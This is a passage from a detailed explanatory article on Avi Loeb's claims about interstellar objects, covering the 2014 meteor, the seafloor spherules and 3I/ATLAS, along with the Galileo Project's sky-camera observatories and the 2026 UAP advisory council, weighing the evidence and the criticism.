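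The catalogue publishes no error margins. A scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory told Siraj and Loeb privately that each component of the velocity was accurate to within 10%. Assuming that errors follow a bell curve, they calculated a chance of 5.5 in 100 million that the meteor was bound to the Sun. About 200 meteors in the catalogue had recorded speeds, so the chance that any of them would look this convincing by mistake was about one in 100,000, which is how they arrived at 99.999% confidence. But a bell curve describes ordinary errors and gives little information about how often a sensor gets something badly wrong. Siraj and Loeb themselves noted that two of ten fireballs checked by other instruments had speed discrepancies of up to 28%.

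US Space Command supported them in a letter to NASA dated 1 March 2022. In *Peak-Brightness Localization of the CNEOS 2014-01-08 (IM1) Fireball* (2024), Loeb describes the letter as confirming the interstellar origin at the 99.999% level. *How likely is the interstellar origin of CNEOS14?* (2024) describes it only as a statement that the data were accurate enough to indicate an interstellar path. The military did not release the measurements behind the letter, and NASA said a month after it that the evidence was inconclusive.

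Peter Brown, a meteor physicist at the University of Western Ontario, and Jiří Borovička concluded in 2023 that the reported speed was most probably a measurement error. Errors tend to grow with speed, so the speeds of the fastest meteors are the least certain. Others found the number of interstellar candidates in the catalogue suspiciously high. According to *Interstellar Objects and Exocomets* (2023), they made up about one in 900 of its fireballs, compared with one in 80,000 meteors tracked by a Canadian radar. *Oort cloud perturbations as a source of hyperbolic Earth impactors* (2023) adds that six candidates all had orbits tilted by less than 25 degrees. Interstellar objects should arrive from every direction, so bad data is one possible explanation.

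The meteor's estimated strength also depends on its catalogued speed. Siraj and Loeb (2022), in *New Constraints on the Composition and Initial Speed of CNEOS 2014-01-08*, calculated that it had withstood an air pressure of 113 to 194 megapascals before breaking up. Loeb argued that it was stronger than iron meteorites and might be artificial. But the pressure rises with the square of the speed. If the meteor was moving at half the catalogued speed, the pressure was a quarter as great, and an ordinary rock is a much more plausible explanation.

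Loeb co-wrote the most useful study of these errors, *Calibration of CNEOS Fireball Velocities and the Robustness of Nominally Hyperbolic Events* (Duran and Loeb, 2026), which compared 19 catalogue entries with independent measurements. The speed errors scatter by 0.9 kilometres per second for the best recent comparisons, but by 5.1 for the eight events before 2018, where the largest error is 8. One direction was off by 71 degrees, though the video used to check it was uncalibrated. The 2014 meteor could have been in orbit around the Sun only if its recorded speed was off by about half or its direction by 42 degrees. An error that large would be extraordinary, but 19 events are too few to rule it out, and none of them was moving as fast as the 2014 meteor.

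Duran and Loeb's preferred error model still gives odds of only about one in 50,000 that the meteor was bound to the Sun. They caution that such figures depend almost entirely on how often large errors occur, and their data put that rate anywhere between 1% and 41%. From surveys of larger interstellar objects, they also estimate that the expected number of real interstellar meteors among the catalogue's usable entries since 2018 is less than 0.001. They conclude that a secure identification needs an independent three-dimensional track of the same fireball, which nobody has for the 2014 meteor.

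Revised or conflicting velocity measurements have cast doubt on two newer candidates. In *Two Robust Interstellar Meteor Candidates in the Post-2018 CNEOS Fireball Database* (2026), Loeb and Richard Cloete included a fireball over the Barents Sea in February 2025 and put the odds that it was bound to the Sun at less than three in a million. Within a day of the preprint's appearance, the catalogue reversed the sign of one component of the fireball's velocity, which made the object comfortably bound. *A High-Likelihood Polar Interstellar Meteor Candidate* (2026) presented a fireball of 1 April 2026, which the catalogue lists at 69 kilometres per second. Lightning detectors on two weather satellites measured about 57 kilometres per second, just below the speed needed for an interstellar orbit. Duran and Loeb call that case unresolved.

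### The search area and the truck

*An Ocean Expedition by the Galileo Project to Retrieve Fragments* (2022) proposed searching a square of ocean ten kilometres on a side. Siraj and Loeb tried to narrow this area using data from a seismometer on Manus Island, about 86 kilometres from the fireball. Sound from the explosion would take nearly five minutes to reach the island and shake the ground there, so they could calculate the distance from the delay. They found a signal at about the right time and used it to reduce the area to 16 square kilometres.

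Fernando, Mialle and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Seismic and acoustic signals from the 2014 'Interstellar Meteor'* that the signal came from a passing vehicle, which Benjamin Fernando publicly called a truck. The vibration travelled along the ground as a wave. Its direction changed by about 90 degrees a minute, following a road between the seismometer and a local hospital. The station recorded many similar signals, mostly between four in the morning and nine at night. At a second station, in Australia, Fernando's team found nothing at the time Siraj and Loeb had given.

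Fernando's team also used recordings from three listening stations built to detect nuclear tests, which had picked up low-frequency sound, probably from the meteor. The team's best estimate of the meteor's position was 170 kilometres from the official one. This evidence is much weaker than the evidence for the truck, because the region of uncertainty covers 227,000 square kilometres, nearly the size of the United Kingdom, and includes the official position.

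Loeb replied that the seismometor had been a secondary check, and that he had chosen the site from the satellites' record of the flash. This is a reasonable answer, since the Defense Department's box, about 11 kilometres on a side, does not depend on the seismometer reading. Fernando's work does not show that the box is wrong. But the catalogue and a separate official notice give positions for the fireball that are 57 kilometres apart, several times the width of the box. Fernando and colleagues also cite a 2019 study in which fewer than half of the catalogue's positions agreed with other measurements to within the stated error.

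### Spherules from the seafloor

The Galileo Project organized the expedition, which ran from 14 to 28 June 2023, and Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, paid for it. The crew used a 40-metre catamaran, the M/V Silver Star, to tow a 200-kilogram sled carrying 300 strong magnets across the seabed, covering 0.06 square kilometres in 26 runs. They sieved and dried the black slurry from the magnets, then used tweezers and a microscope to pick out about 850 particles, mostly spherules between 0.1 and 1.3 millimetres across.

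Spherules were to be expected at the site. In *Chemical Classification of Spherules Recovered From The Pacific Ocean Site*, Loeb, Jacobsen and colleagues (2024) calculated that the normal fall of cosmic dust would leave about 900 larger spherules on an area this size in ten years. They took this as a sign that the sled worked well. It also means that the number found is not evidence that any came from the 2014 meteor, so the case for that origin depends on the spherules' chemistry.

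About 78% of the spherules resembled primitive meteorites. The other 22% were closer in composition to a planet's crust, where melting has separated the elements. The team analysed 68 particles by mass spectrometry and found 12 that were unusually rich in beryllium, lanthanum and uranium, with up to a thousand times the level in primitive meteorites. They named this type BeLaU, after the elements' chemical symbols, and estimated that it might make up a tenth of the collection. The closest match from elsewhere in the Solar System was a type of lunar rock, though the match was poor.

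Patricio Gallardo proposed in October 2023 that the BeLaU spherules were coal ash, which ships and power stations have released for more than a century. Loeb's team responded by comparing the levels of 55 elements in the spherules and in a standard sample of coal ash. The ash contained 10 to 100 times as much zinc, arsenic, lead and other elements that evaporate easily as the spherules did, and a tenth to a third as much beryllium, iron and several others. This is good evidence that the spherules are not that kind of ash, but it is less conclusive about coal ash in general, because one standard cannot represent every coal and furnace.

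Another proposal is harder to dismiss. *Be,La,U-rich spherules as microtektites of terrestrial laterites* (2024) argues that the BeLaU spherules are droplets of laterite, a tropical soil rich in iron and aluminium, that an asteroid impact melted and threw into the air. Loeb's team had compared the spherules with droplets from a known ancient impact in the region and found that the spherules contained too much iron to match. The team also argued that anything prehistoric would be buried too deep for the sled to reach. But the droplets used for comparison came from ordinary crust, so the mismatch does not exclude an origin in iron-rich soil, and currents and animals can stir up older sediment.

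The spherules' locations also give Loeb's case little support. The team found BeLaU spherules on five runs, one of which, run 17, was outside the Defense Department's box. The team correctly answers that nobody knows how widely the debris spread, but that uncertainty also makes the site harder to test. The title of the first preprint, in August 2023, described the spherules as "of likely extrasolar composition". After peer review, the team called their origin unknown in the 2024 paper and wrote that "we cannot prove" that any of the material came from the meteor.

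Newspapers had by then been reporting the claim for months. In early July 2023, before the laboratory work was finished, Loeb was saying that the fragments might come from an alien spacecraft. Steve Desch of Arizona State University told the New York Times that month that Loeb's claims were "polluting good science" and that some colleagues now refused to review his work. Brown was disturbed that Loeb had not engaged with meteor experts. Refusing to review his papers does little to improve them, and the change between the two versions suggests that review helped here. But many people who read about a possible spacecraft in July probably never heard about the more careful paper.

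The seismic location is the only step in the argument that has clearly failed. The interstellar orbit is disputed, and the US government could do much to settle the dispute by releasing the sensor data and their errors. The official search box may be right. Nothing yet connects the spherules to the meteor, and an interstellar orbit would not change that. The best test would be to find a larger fragment and measure its isotope ratios, the proportions of heavier and lighter atoms of the same element. Siraj and Loeb suggested in 2019 that unusual ratios could identify interstellar material. Loeb's team plans a second expedition to look for larger pieces and to sample control regions far away. If those regions contain just as many BeLaU spherules, the claim that the spherules came from the meteor will be seriously weakened.

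### *Interstellar*

Loeb's second popular book on the subject, *Interstellar: The Search for Extraterrestrial Life and Our Future in the Stars*, came out on 29 August 2023, two months after the ship returned. He wrote it too early to include the expedition's results, so it describes the expedition as a plan. While *Extraterrestrial* argued that one object might be artificial, *Interstellar* argues that scientists should now search systematically for alien technology inside the Solar System, and that people should consider in advance what they would do if they found some.

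In the book, Loeb proposes looking for objects on the seafloor, in the sky and passing through the Solar System. He thinks a discovery would make humanity better as well as more knowledgeable. He told Fox News that noticing a neighbour might be "a wake-up call that will bring us together", and that people could learn from civilizations more accomplished than their own. He also wants humans to spread beyond the Earth. A search can be worthwhile even if the 2014 meteor was only a rock, but the claim that a discovery would improve people morally is much more speculative.

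Reviews of *Interstellar* were mixed. Sarah Scoles wrote in Undark that Loeb "makes solid points about how modern science works", but found the book disorganized and rambling, with two pages that go from Plato's cave to quantum tunnelling and Albert Camus. Her larger objection was that current science does not support the basis of his argument. Patrick Rapa of the Philadelphia Inquirer put the book on his list of the best books for September and called Loeb's speculation useful and fun, but noted that his peers did not support it.

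### 3I/ATLAS and improbable coincidences

On 1 July 2025 a survey telescope in Chile discovered a third interstellar object, now called 3I/ATLAS. The second, Borisov, had been an obvious comet in 2019, and Loeb made no great claims about it. Within weeks of the new discovery, he listed reasons to suspect that 3I/ATLAS was different. It travelled in the opposite direction to the planets, close to the plane of their orbits. Its path took it fairly near Venus, Mars and Jupiter, and he put the probability of that combination at 0.005%. He estimated from its brightness that it was 20 kilometres across, and *The Loeb Scale* (2025) argues that astronomers should have seen a million smaller objects before one so large. The paper also reported no sign of gas. It put 3I/ATLAS at level 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, which means that it deserved investigation as possible technology but not that it was artificial.

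Loeb's figure for the orbit is easy to check. The tilt of an orbit depends on the direction of a line at right angles to its plane. If orbits are random, that line is equally likely to point anywhere on a sphere. The directions within 5 degrees of exactly opposite to the Earth's form a small cap, and its share of the whole sphere is

(1 − cos 5°)/2 = 0.0019,

or about 0.2%, as Loeb says. The arithmetic is right, but he chose this feature after seeing the object. An orbit in the same direction as the planets would have been equally noticeable, and so might one lined up with the Sun's equator or the plane of the galaxy. Somebody who checks fifty independent features, each with a one-in-500 chance, has about a one-in-ten chance of finding at least one of them. The 5-degree limit comes from the object too, since its orbit is tilted by just under that.

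A small probability for a comet also does not determine the probability for a spacecraft. On the very generous assumption that a craft would certainly travel in this plane, the alignment is about 525 times as likely for a craft as for a random comet. Someone who previously thought that one interstellar object in a million was a craft should now put the chance at about one in 1,900, and still expect a comet. Loeb also cannot simply multiply the probabilities of his coincidences together, because an object moving in the plane of the planets is already more likely to pass near them. A fair test would be to predict that the next interstellar objects will have the same alignment, which ʻOumuamua and Borisov did not have.

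The physical anomalies were more worth pursuing, and observations soon explained the main ones. The 20-kilometre size estimate for 3I/ATLAS assumed that all the light came from a solid surface, but much of it came from surrounding dust. Hubble images showed that the solid part was at most 5.6 kilometres across. *Technosignature Searches of Interstellar Objects* (2025) cites observations of a faint cloud and tail, and of a chemical trace of water, and concludes that the evidence strongly supports a comet. Early observations had failed to detect gas because the object was so distant and faint.

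*A Search for Radio Technosignatures from Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS* (2025) describes a search for artificial radio signals with the Allen Telescope Array in California, and *Breakthrough Listen Observations of 3I/ATLAS with the Green Bank Telescope* (2025) reports no credible artificial signals between 1 and 12 gigahertz. In November 2025 NASA's associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, said that "all evidence points to it being a comet". In 2026 Cordiner and colleagues reported an unusual mix of isotopes, which *When Should Science Act on an Interstellar Anomaly?* (2026) describes as consistent with formation somewhere cold and distant.

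Loeb conceded that 3I/ATLAS was "most likely" a comet but continued to discuss the possibility that it was alien technology. In the July 2025 preprint *Is the Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS Alien Technology?*, he, Adam Hibberd and Adam Crowl had already considered the idea of a hostile probe and concluded that a natural object, probably a comet, was "by far the most likely outcome". That summer he told Newsweek that the object "might have targeted the inner Solar System".

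## The Galileo Project and the White House council on unidentified objects

Loeb based his claims about ʻOumuamua, the 2014 meteor and 3I/ATLAS on observations from instruments that other people had built for other purposes. With the Galileo Project he set out to build his own. In early June 2021 NASA's new administrator, Bill Nelson, called for a scientific analysis of UAP. Two days later Loeb emailed the agency to propose one, but nobody replied. On 25 June the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, sent Congress a report on 144 sightings, mostly by military personnel, of which it could explain only one.

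Loeb went ahead without NASA and announced the project on 26 July, with Frank Laukien, head of the scientific instrument maker Bruker, as co-founder. The Harvard Crimson reported that the press release cited the intelligence report as one reason for the project, and that ʻOumuamua was another inspiration. Loeb told Inside Outer Space (2021) that private donors had given $1.755 million to his research funds at Harvard, and that the most ambitious goals would require ten times as much. He later estimated that finding out what UAP are would cost around $100 million.

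### Looking for objects instead of signals

Most searches for other civilizations have used radio telescopes to listen for transmissions from distant stars. This works only if a civilization transmits at the right time and on a frequency astronomers are monitoring. A physical object can outlast its makers by millions of years, and people can photograph it or perhaps even pick it up, but only if it has come here. A radio telescope can check thousands of stars, while the project's cameras lose sight of an airliner within a few tens of kilometres.

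The project has three aims. The first is to obtain clear images and other measurements of UAP. The second is to find more interstellar objects like ʻOumuamua, using software that searches data from the Rubin Observatory, and to design a spacecraft that could intercept one, at an estimated cost of $1 billion. The third is to look for small alien satellites around the Earth, since an object in a high enough orbit could stay there for millions of years and would flash now and then as it turned in the sunlight.

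Ordinary observatories are badly suited to studying UAP because, as *Overview of the Galileo Project* (2022) explains, they look at very distant objects and see only a small part of the sky at a time. The project wanted to watch the whole sky continuously. Its launch announcement, which Space War's *Galileo Project to search for ET artifacts in galactic space* reproduced, also promised radar. The instruments the project has built since then are passive, so they only receive signals.

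### How an observatory works

The project developed its first observatory at a site in Massachusetts, surrounded by forest and within five miles of a regional airport. *Commissioning an All-Sky Infrared Camera Array for Detection of Airborne Objects* (Domine, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) lists infrared, visible-light and ultraviolet cameras, microphones, radio receivers, a magnetic field sensor, a charged-particle counter and a weather station. If several different instruments record the same object, the detection is less likely to be the result of a fault in one of them.

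The first instrument the Galileo Project tested was a set of eight infrared cameras under a fibreglass dome, nicknamed the Dalek. Seven stand in a circle, tilted 30 degrees upwards, and the eighth points straight up. They record the heat that objects give off at everyday temperatures, so they also work at night. Their windows are made of germanium because ordinary glass blocks this infrared light. Direct sunlight can damage the sensors, so a motorized shade covers each camera as the Sun crosses its view, and the south-facing cameras are covered for much of the day.

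The team has to correct for the distortion of each lens before it can turn a position in the picture into a direction in the sky. The usual method is to photograph a chessboard, but these cameras detect only heat, so the team cut a grid out of sheet metal, chilled it to −20 °C and held it in front of a plate heated to 50 °C.

The team then has to find out exactly where each camera is pointing. Astronomers would normally use the stars, which these cameras cannot detect, so the team uses aircraft. Most aircraft over the United States carry a transponder that broadcasts their position every second or two. Software compares where an aircraft appears in the picture with its true direction, and calculates the camera orientation that makes the two agree. The team repeats this every week with at least 20 aircraft, in case wind or maintenance has moved a camera.

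A machine-learning program called YOLO ("You Only Look Once") then searches each frame for objects. The team trained it on about 800,000 computer-generated aircraft, birds, balloons and drones, and on real recordings. A second program, SORT, predicts where each object should appear in the next frame and matches that prediction to YOLO's detections, tracing the object's path across the picture.

For a trial search, Domine and colleagues flagged paths that wandered. They divided the length of the path, L, by the straight-line distance between its ends, d:

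sinuosity = L/d.

A straight path has a sinuosity of 1, and a half-circle about 1.57. The team flagged every path above 3 and then checked the recordings by eye. They called this a "toy" search, meant to test the method.

### Five months of recordings

Between January and May 2024, the array recorded 502,015 paths. The test flagged 81,873 of them, about 16%, and 144 were still ambiguous after the team examined the flagged paths. Most of the flagged objects were clouds. A cloud may hardly move, so its path ends close to where it began, and small errors in locating its centre add enough length to push the ratio above 3.

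The team could not recognize the ambiguous objects, but all of them had plausible ordinary explanations. The main difficulty was that one set of cameras cannot measure distance. An insect flying at one metre per second ten metres from the camera crosses the picture as quickly as an object ten kilometres away moving at three times the speed of sound. To call an object anomalous, the team would need to know its distance and use that to calculate a speed or size that no known aircraft, animal or weather could explain.

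The 144 cases are not a reliable count of strange objects either. The system detected only 3,678 of the 27,467 aircraft that came within ten kilometres, partly because cameras were often off or pointing elsewhere. In tests with artificial videos, the software broke each path into about three pieces on average. After allowing for such errors, Domine and colleagues could say with 95% confidence only that the cameras' view had been crossed by fewer than 18,271 paths of the kind they had flagged as unusual. The array could also miss the fastest objects, such as anything ten kilometres away moving at more than two kilometres per second, and some of the most striking UAP reports describe speeds like that.

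### Measuring distances near Las Vegas

The project was slow to produce data. A rival group of physicists pointed out in *Initial Results From the First Field Expedition of UAPx* (2023) that, apart from the ocean expedition, the project had published plans for instruments but no results from the field. *The New Science of Unidentified Aerospace-Undersea Phenomena (UAP)* (2025) lists one observatory in operation in October 2024, a second under construction and a third in early planning.

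By October 2026 there were five sites, three of them near Las Vegas. Loeb, Delacroix and colleagues (2026), in *An Assessment of the Triangulation Capabilities of a Multi-Site All-Sky Infrared Camera*, used these three to measure distance. Each site gives a line of sight to an object, and the object is where the lines cross. Small errors in direction mean that they never quite meet, so the software picks the point that lies closest to all of them, giving more weight to the more accurate cameras. At best, the error in distance is roughly

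R²δ/b,

where R is the distance to the object, δ the error in direction as an angle in radians and b the distance between the sites. A typical camera is off by 0.0047 radians, about a quarter of a degree. For an aircraft 12 kilometres away the formula gives an error of about 70 metres from two sites ten kilometres apart, and 340 metres from two sites only two kilometres apart. Two of the Las Vegas sites are that close together, and they produced most of the large overestimates of speed.

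Small errors in position can also make an ordinary aircraft seem to accelerate enormously, because the team calculates speed and acceleration from changes in position between frames, and the cameras take 60 frames a second. Before the team smoothed the data, airliners typically seemed to accelerate at about 5,100 metres per second squared, or 520 times the acceleration of gravity. After smoothing, the typical error was 0.7. The software can also mistake two objects seen from different sites for the same one, and so place an imaginary object where the two lines of sight cross. To prevent this, it checks that both paths imply nearly the same speed and direction over time.

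Loeb and colleagues analysed one week, 24 to 30 May 2026, in which 21 working cameras recorded 5.3 million paths. When all three sites recorded an aircraft, the measured distance was within 5% of the transponder's figure 99% of the time. Only 365 objects had enough data from all three sites to calculate a reliable speed. Of these, 284 were identified aircraft, 17 were unidentified but flew like aircraft, and 64 were small clouds. Two objects at first seemed to exceed 306 metres per second. The team discarded one track, which the software had linked to an aircraft nine kilometres away. The other was an airliner whose speed the software overestimated as different cameras took over the tracking.

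Loeb and colleagues concluded that nothing they had tracked reliably was anomalous. This is weak evidence about how common strange objects are, because those 365 were a tiny part of what the cameras recorded in a week. It does show that the instruments can now make the measurement that was missing in Massachusetts. Each site near Las Vegas also has four visible-light cameras, which the team had not yet started using.

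### The case for the project and the objections

The best argument for the project is that the existing evidence is poor. *A Civilian Astronomer's Guide to UAP Research* (2024) explains that scientists have avoided the subject because of its stigma and the many reports that rely on blurred images. In 2023 an independent study for NASA recommended collecting data with multiple, well-calibrated sensors, as the project does. Such a survey is worth having even if it finds only aircraft and clouds, provided the team can say how large, close and warm an object must be for the cameras to detect it.

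Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute objects to the project's premise. He compared his own field to looking for unknown animals in a rainforest, and the search for aliens in the Earth's atmosphere to hoping for mermaids or unicorns. But he also said that Loeb's colleagues should be grateful for the effort. At the launch, as Inverse's *Galileo Project* reported, Loeb said that science "should not reject potential extraterrestrial explanations because of social stigma". That answers people who refuse to look, but it doesn't address Shostak's objection that nothing connects the sightings with aliens. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) takes a reasonable middle position. It includes UAP because they logically belong among the places to search, but denies that current data strongly support an alien explanation.

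The staffing has also drawn criticism. In October 2021 the Galileo Project (2021) announced that Luis Elizondo and Christopher Mellon, two former defence officials who campaign for the government to release more about UAP, had joined as research affiliates. Loeb said that the project would benefit from their knowledge and that they shared its goal of identifying UAP. The astrobiologist Caleb Scharf said the project mixed legitimate scientists with people he considered fringe. Neither Elizondo nor Mellon is an author of the two camera papers.

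The project still depends on donors, some of whom have a personal interest in it. The 2026 paper acknowledges Laukien, Eugene Jhong, the Las Vegas venue MSG Sphere, the Richard King Mellon Foundation and the John Templeton Foundation, which also paid for much of the Black Hole Initiative. The donations reportedly came without conditions. Private money lets a project skip the peer review that a government grant would require, although Loeb had sought NASA funding first.

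He also argues that dark matter is just as bizarre as aliens and matters far less to daily life, and that $100 million is about 2% of what the Large Hadron Collider cost. The comparison with dark matter is weak, because astronomers have measured its gravity in several independent ways.

### The UAP Science Advisory Council

In 2026 President Trump ordered his administration to be more open about UFOs, and the Pentagon began publishing files. The order also led to a UAP Governance Board, overseen by ODNI, which first met in June. Loeb told Kovac that an ODNI representative had visited him, and that "they had me at hello". In a mid-June essay, *A UAP Science Advisory Council to the U.S. Government* (Loeb 2026), he wrote that the White House, ODNI, the FBI and others had asked him over the previous week to assemble a research team. Binkley puts the council's first meeting in May, which is hard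 to reconcile with that account.

The council reports to ODNI and to the board, which has representatives from the White House, the FBI, other intelligence agencies and the All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO), the Pentagon office that investigates UAP. The board members' identities are secret. According to Loeb, some of them do classified work and don't want to be exposed.

Loeb chose more than a dozen scientists and UFO activists for the council. Timothy Gallaudet, a retired rear admiral, has warned of UAP controlled by "nonhuman intelligence" and says the United States has recovered crashed craft. Ben Lamm is a billionaire who is trying to revive extinct species. Jennice Vilhauer, a psychologist, will study how encounters affect the people who report them and how clinicians treat those people.

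Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, told Kovac that almost everyone else on the council is more open than he is to extraordinary explanations, including time travellers and beings from other dimensions. He thinks none of that will "pan out" and sees his job as keeping the others grounded. Having one declared sceptic among more than a dozen members is better than having none, but the others could easily outvote him.

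The council has no budget beyond some travel expenses. It meets in private, though Loeb has promised to brief the public, post findings on a website and submit results to peer-reviewed journals. Kovac reports that members will have no access to classified material on UAP and will work from archives such as the files the Pentagon has released. After its first meeting, the council asked the Pentagon for more than 50 videos, images and documents about known incidents.

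It is unclear how much such material can settle. In his essay, Loeb pointed to an AARO report of 5 June 2026 on two days in October 2023, when law enforcement officials reported an orange "mother" orb that released smaller red ones. By his account, 40% of the phenomena reported there remain unexplained. But a case can stay unexplained simply because nobody recorded the distance. AARO concluded in 2025 that the object in "Go Fast", a well-known navy video, was about 13,000 feet up and not unusually fast, although it seems to race just above the sea. AARO attributed much of the apparent speed to the motion of the aircraft filming it. By August 2026 the Pentagon had published five batches of files, according to *Limits on Kinematic Inference from the PURSUE Airborne Sensor Videos* (2026).

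Loeb told Binkley that he starts by assuming UAP are human-made and treats them as a national security question. He also rejects the idea of a cover-up. His impression is that the government is "baffled" by some of the objects, and on this he disagrees with Gallaudet.

Two weeks later, in an interview with Kidon (2026) for *Trump’s 'UFO hunter'*, he sounded less cautious. He argued that officials "do not necessarily think those objects were made by humans", because otherwise they would have used classified channels instead of asking scientists like him. That doesn't follow, because the president had ordered more openness, which is reason enough to invite outsiders, and officials may well be handling the more sensitive cases through classified channels too. Shermer guesses that most people in government don't think UAP are aliens.

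Steve Desch, who had already criticized Loeb over ʻOumuamua and the 2014 meteor, said Loeb's appointment casts doubt on the whole effort. With Loeb in charge, he told the Associated Press, "we're not going to get any closer to answering these questions". Loeb says his critics lack imagination, and that the government could settle the argument about aliens by paying for better data on UAP, which the council has no money to collect itself.
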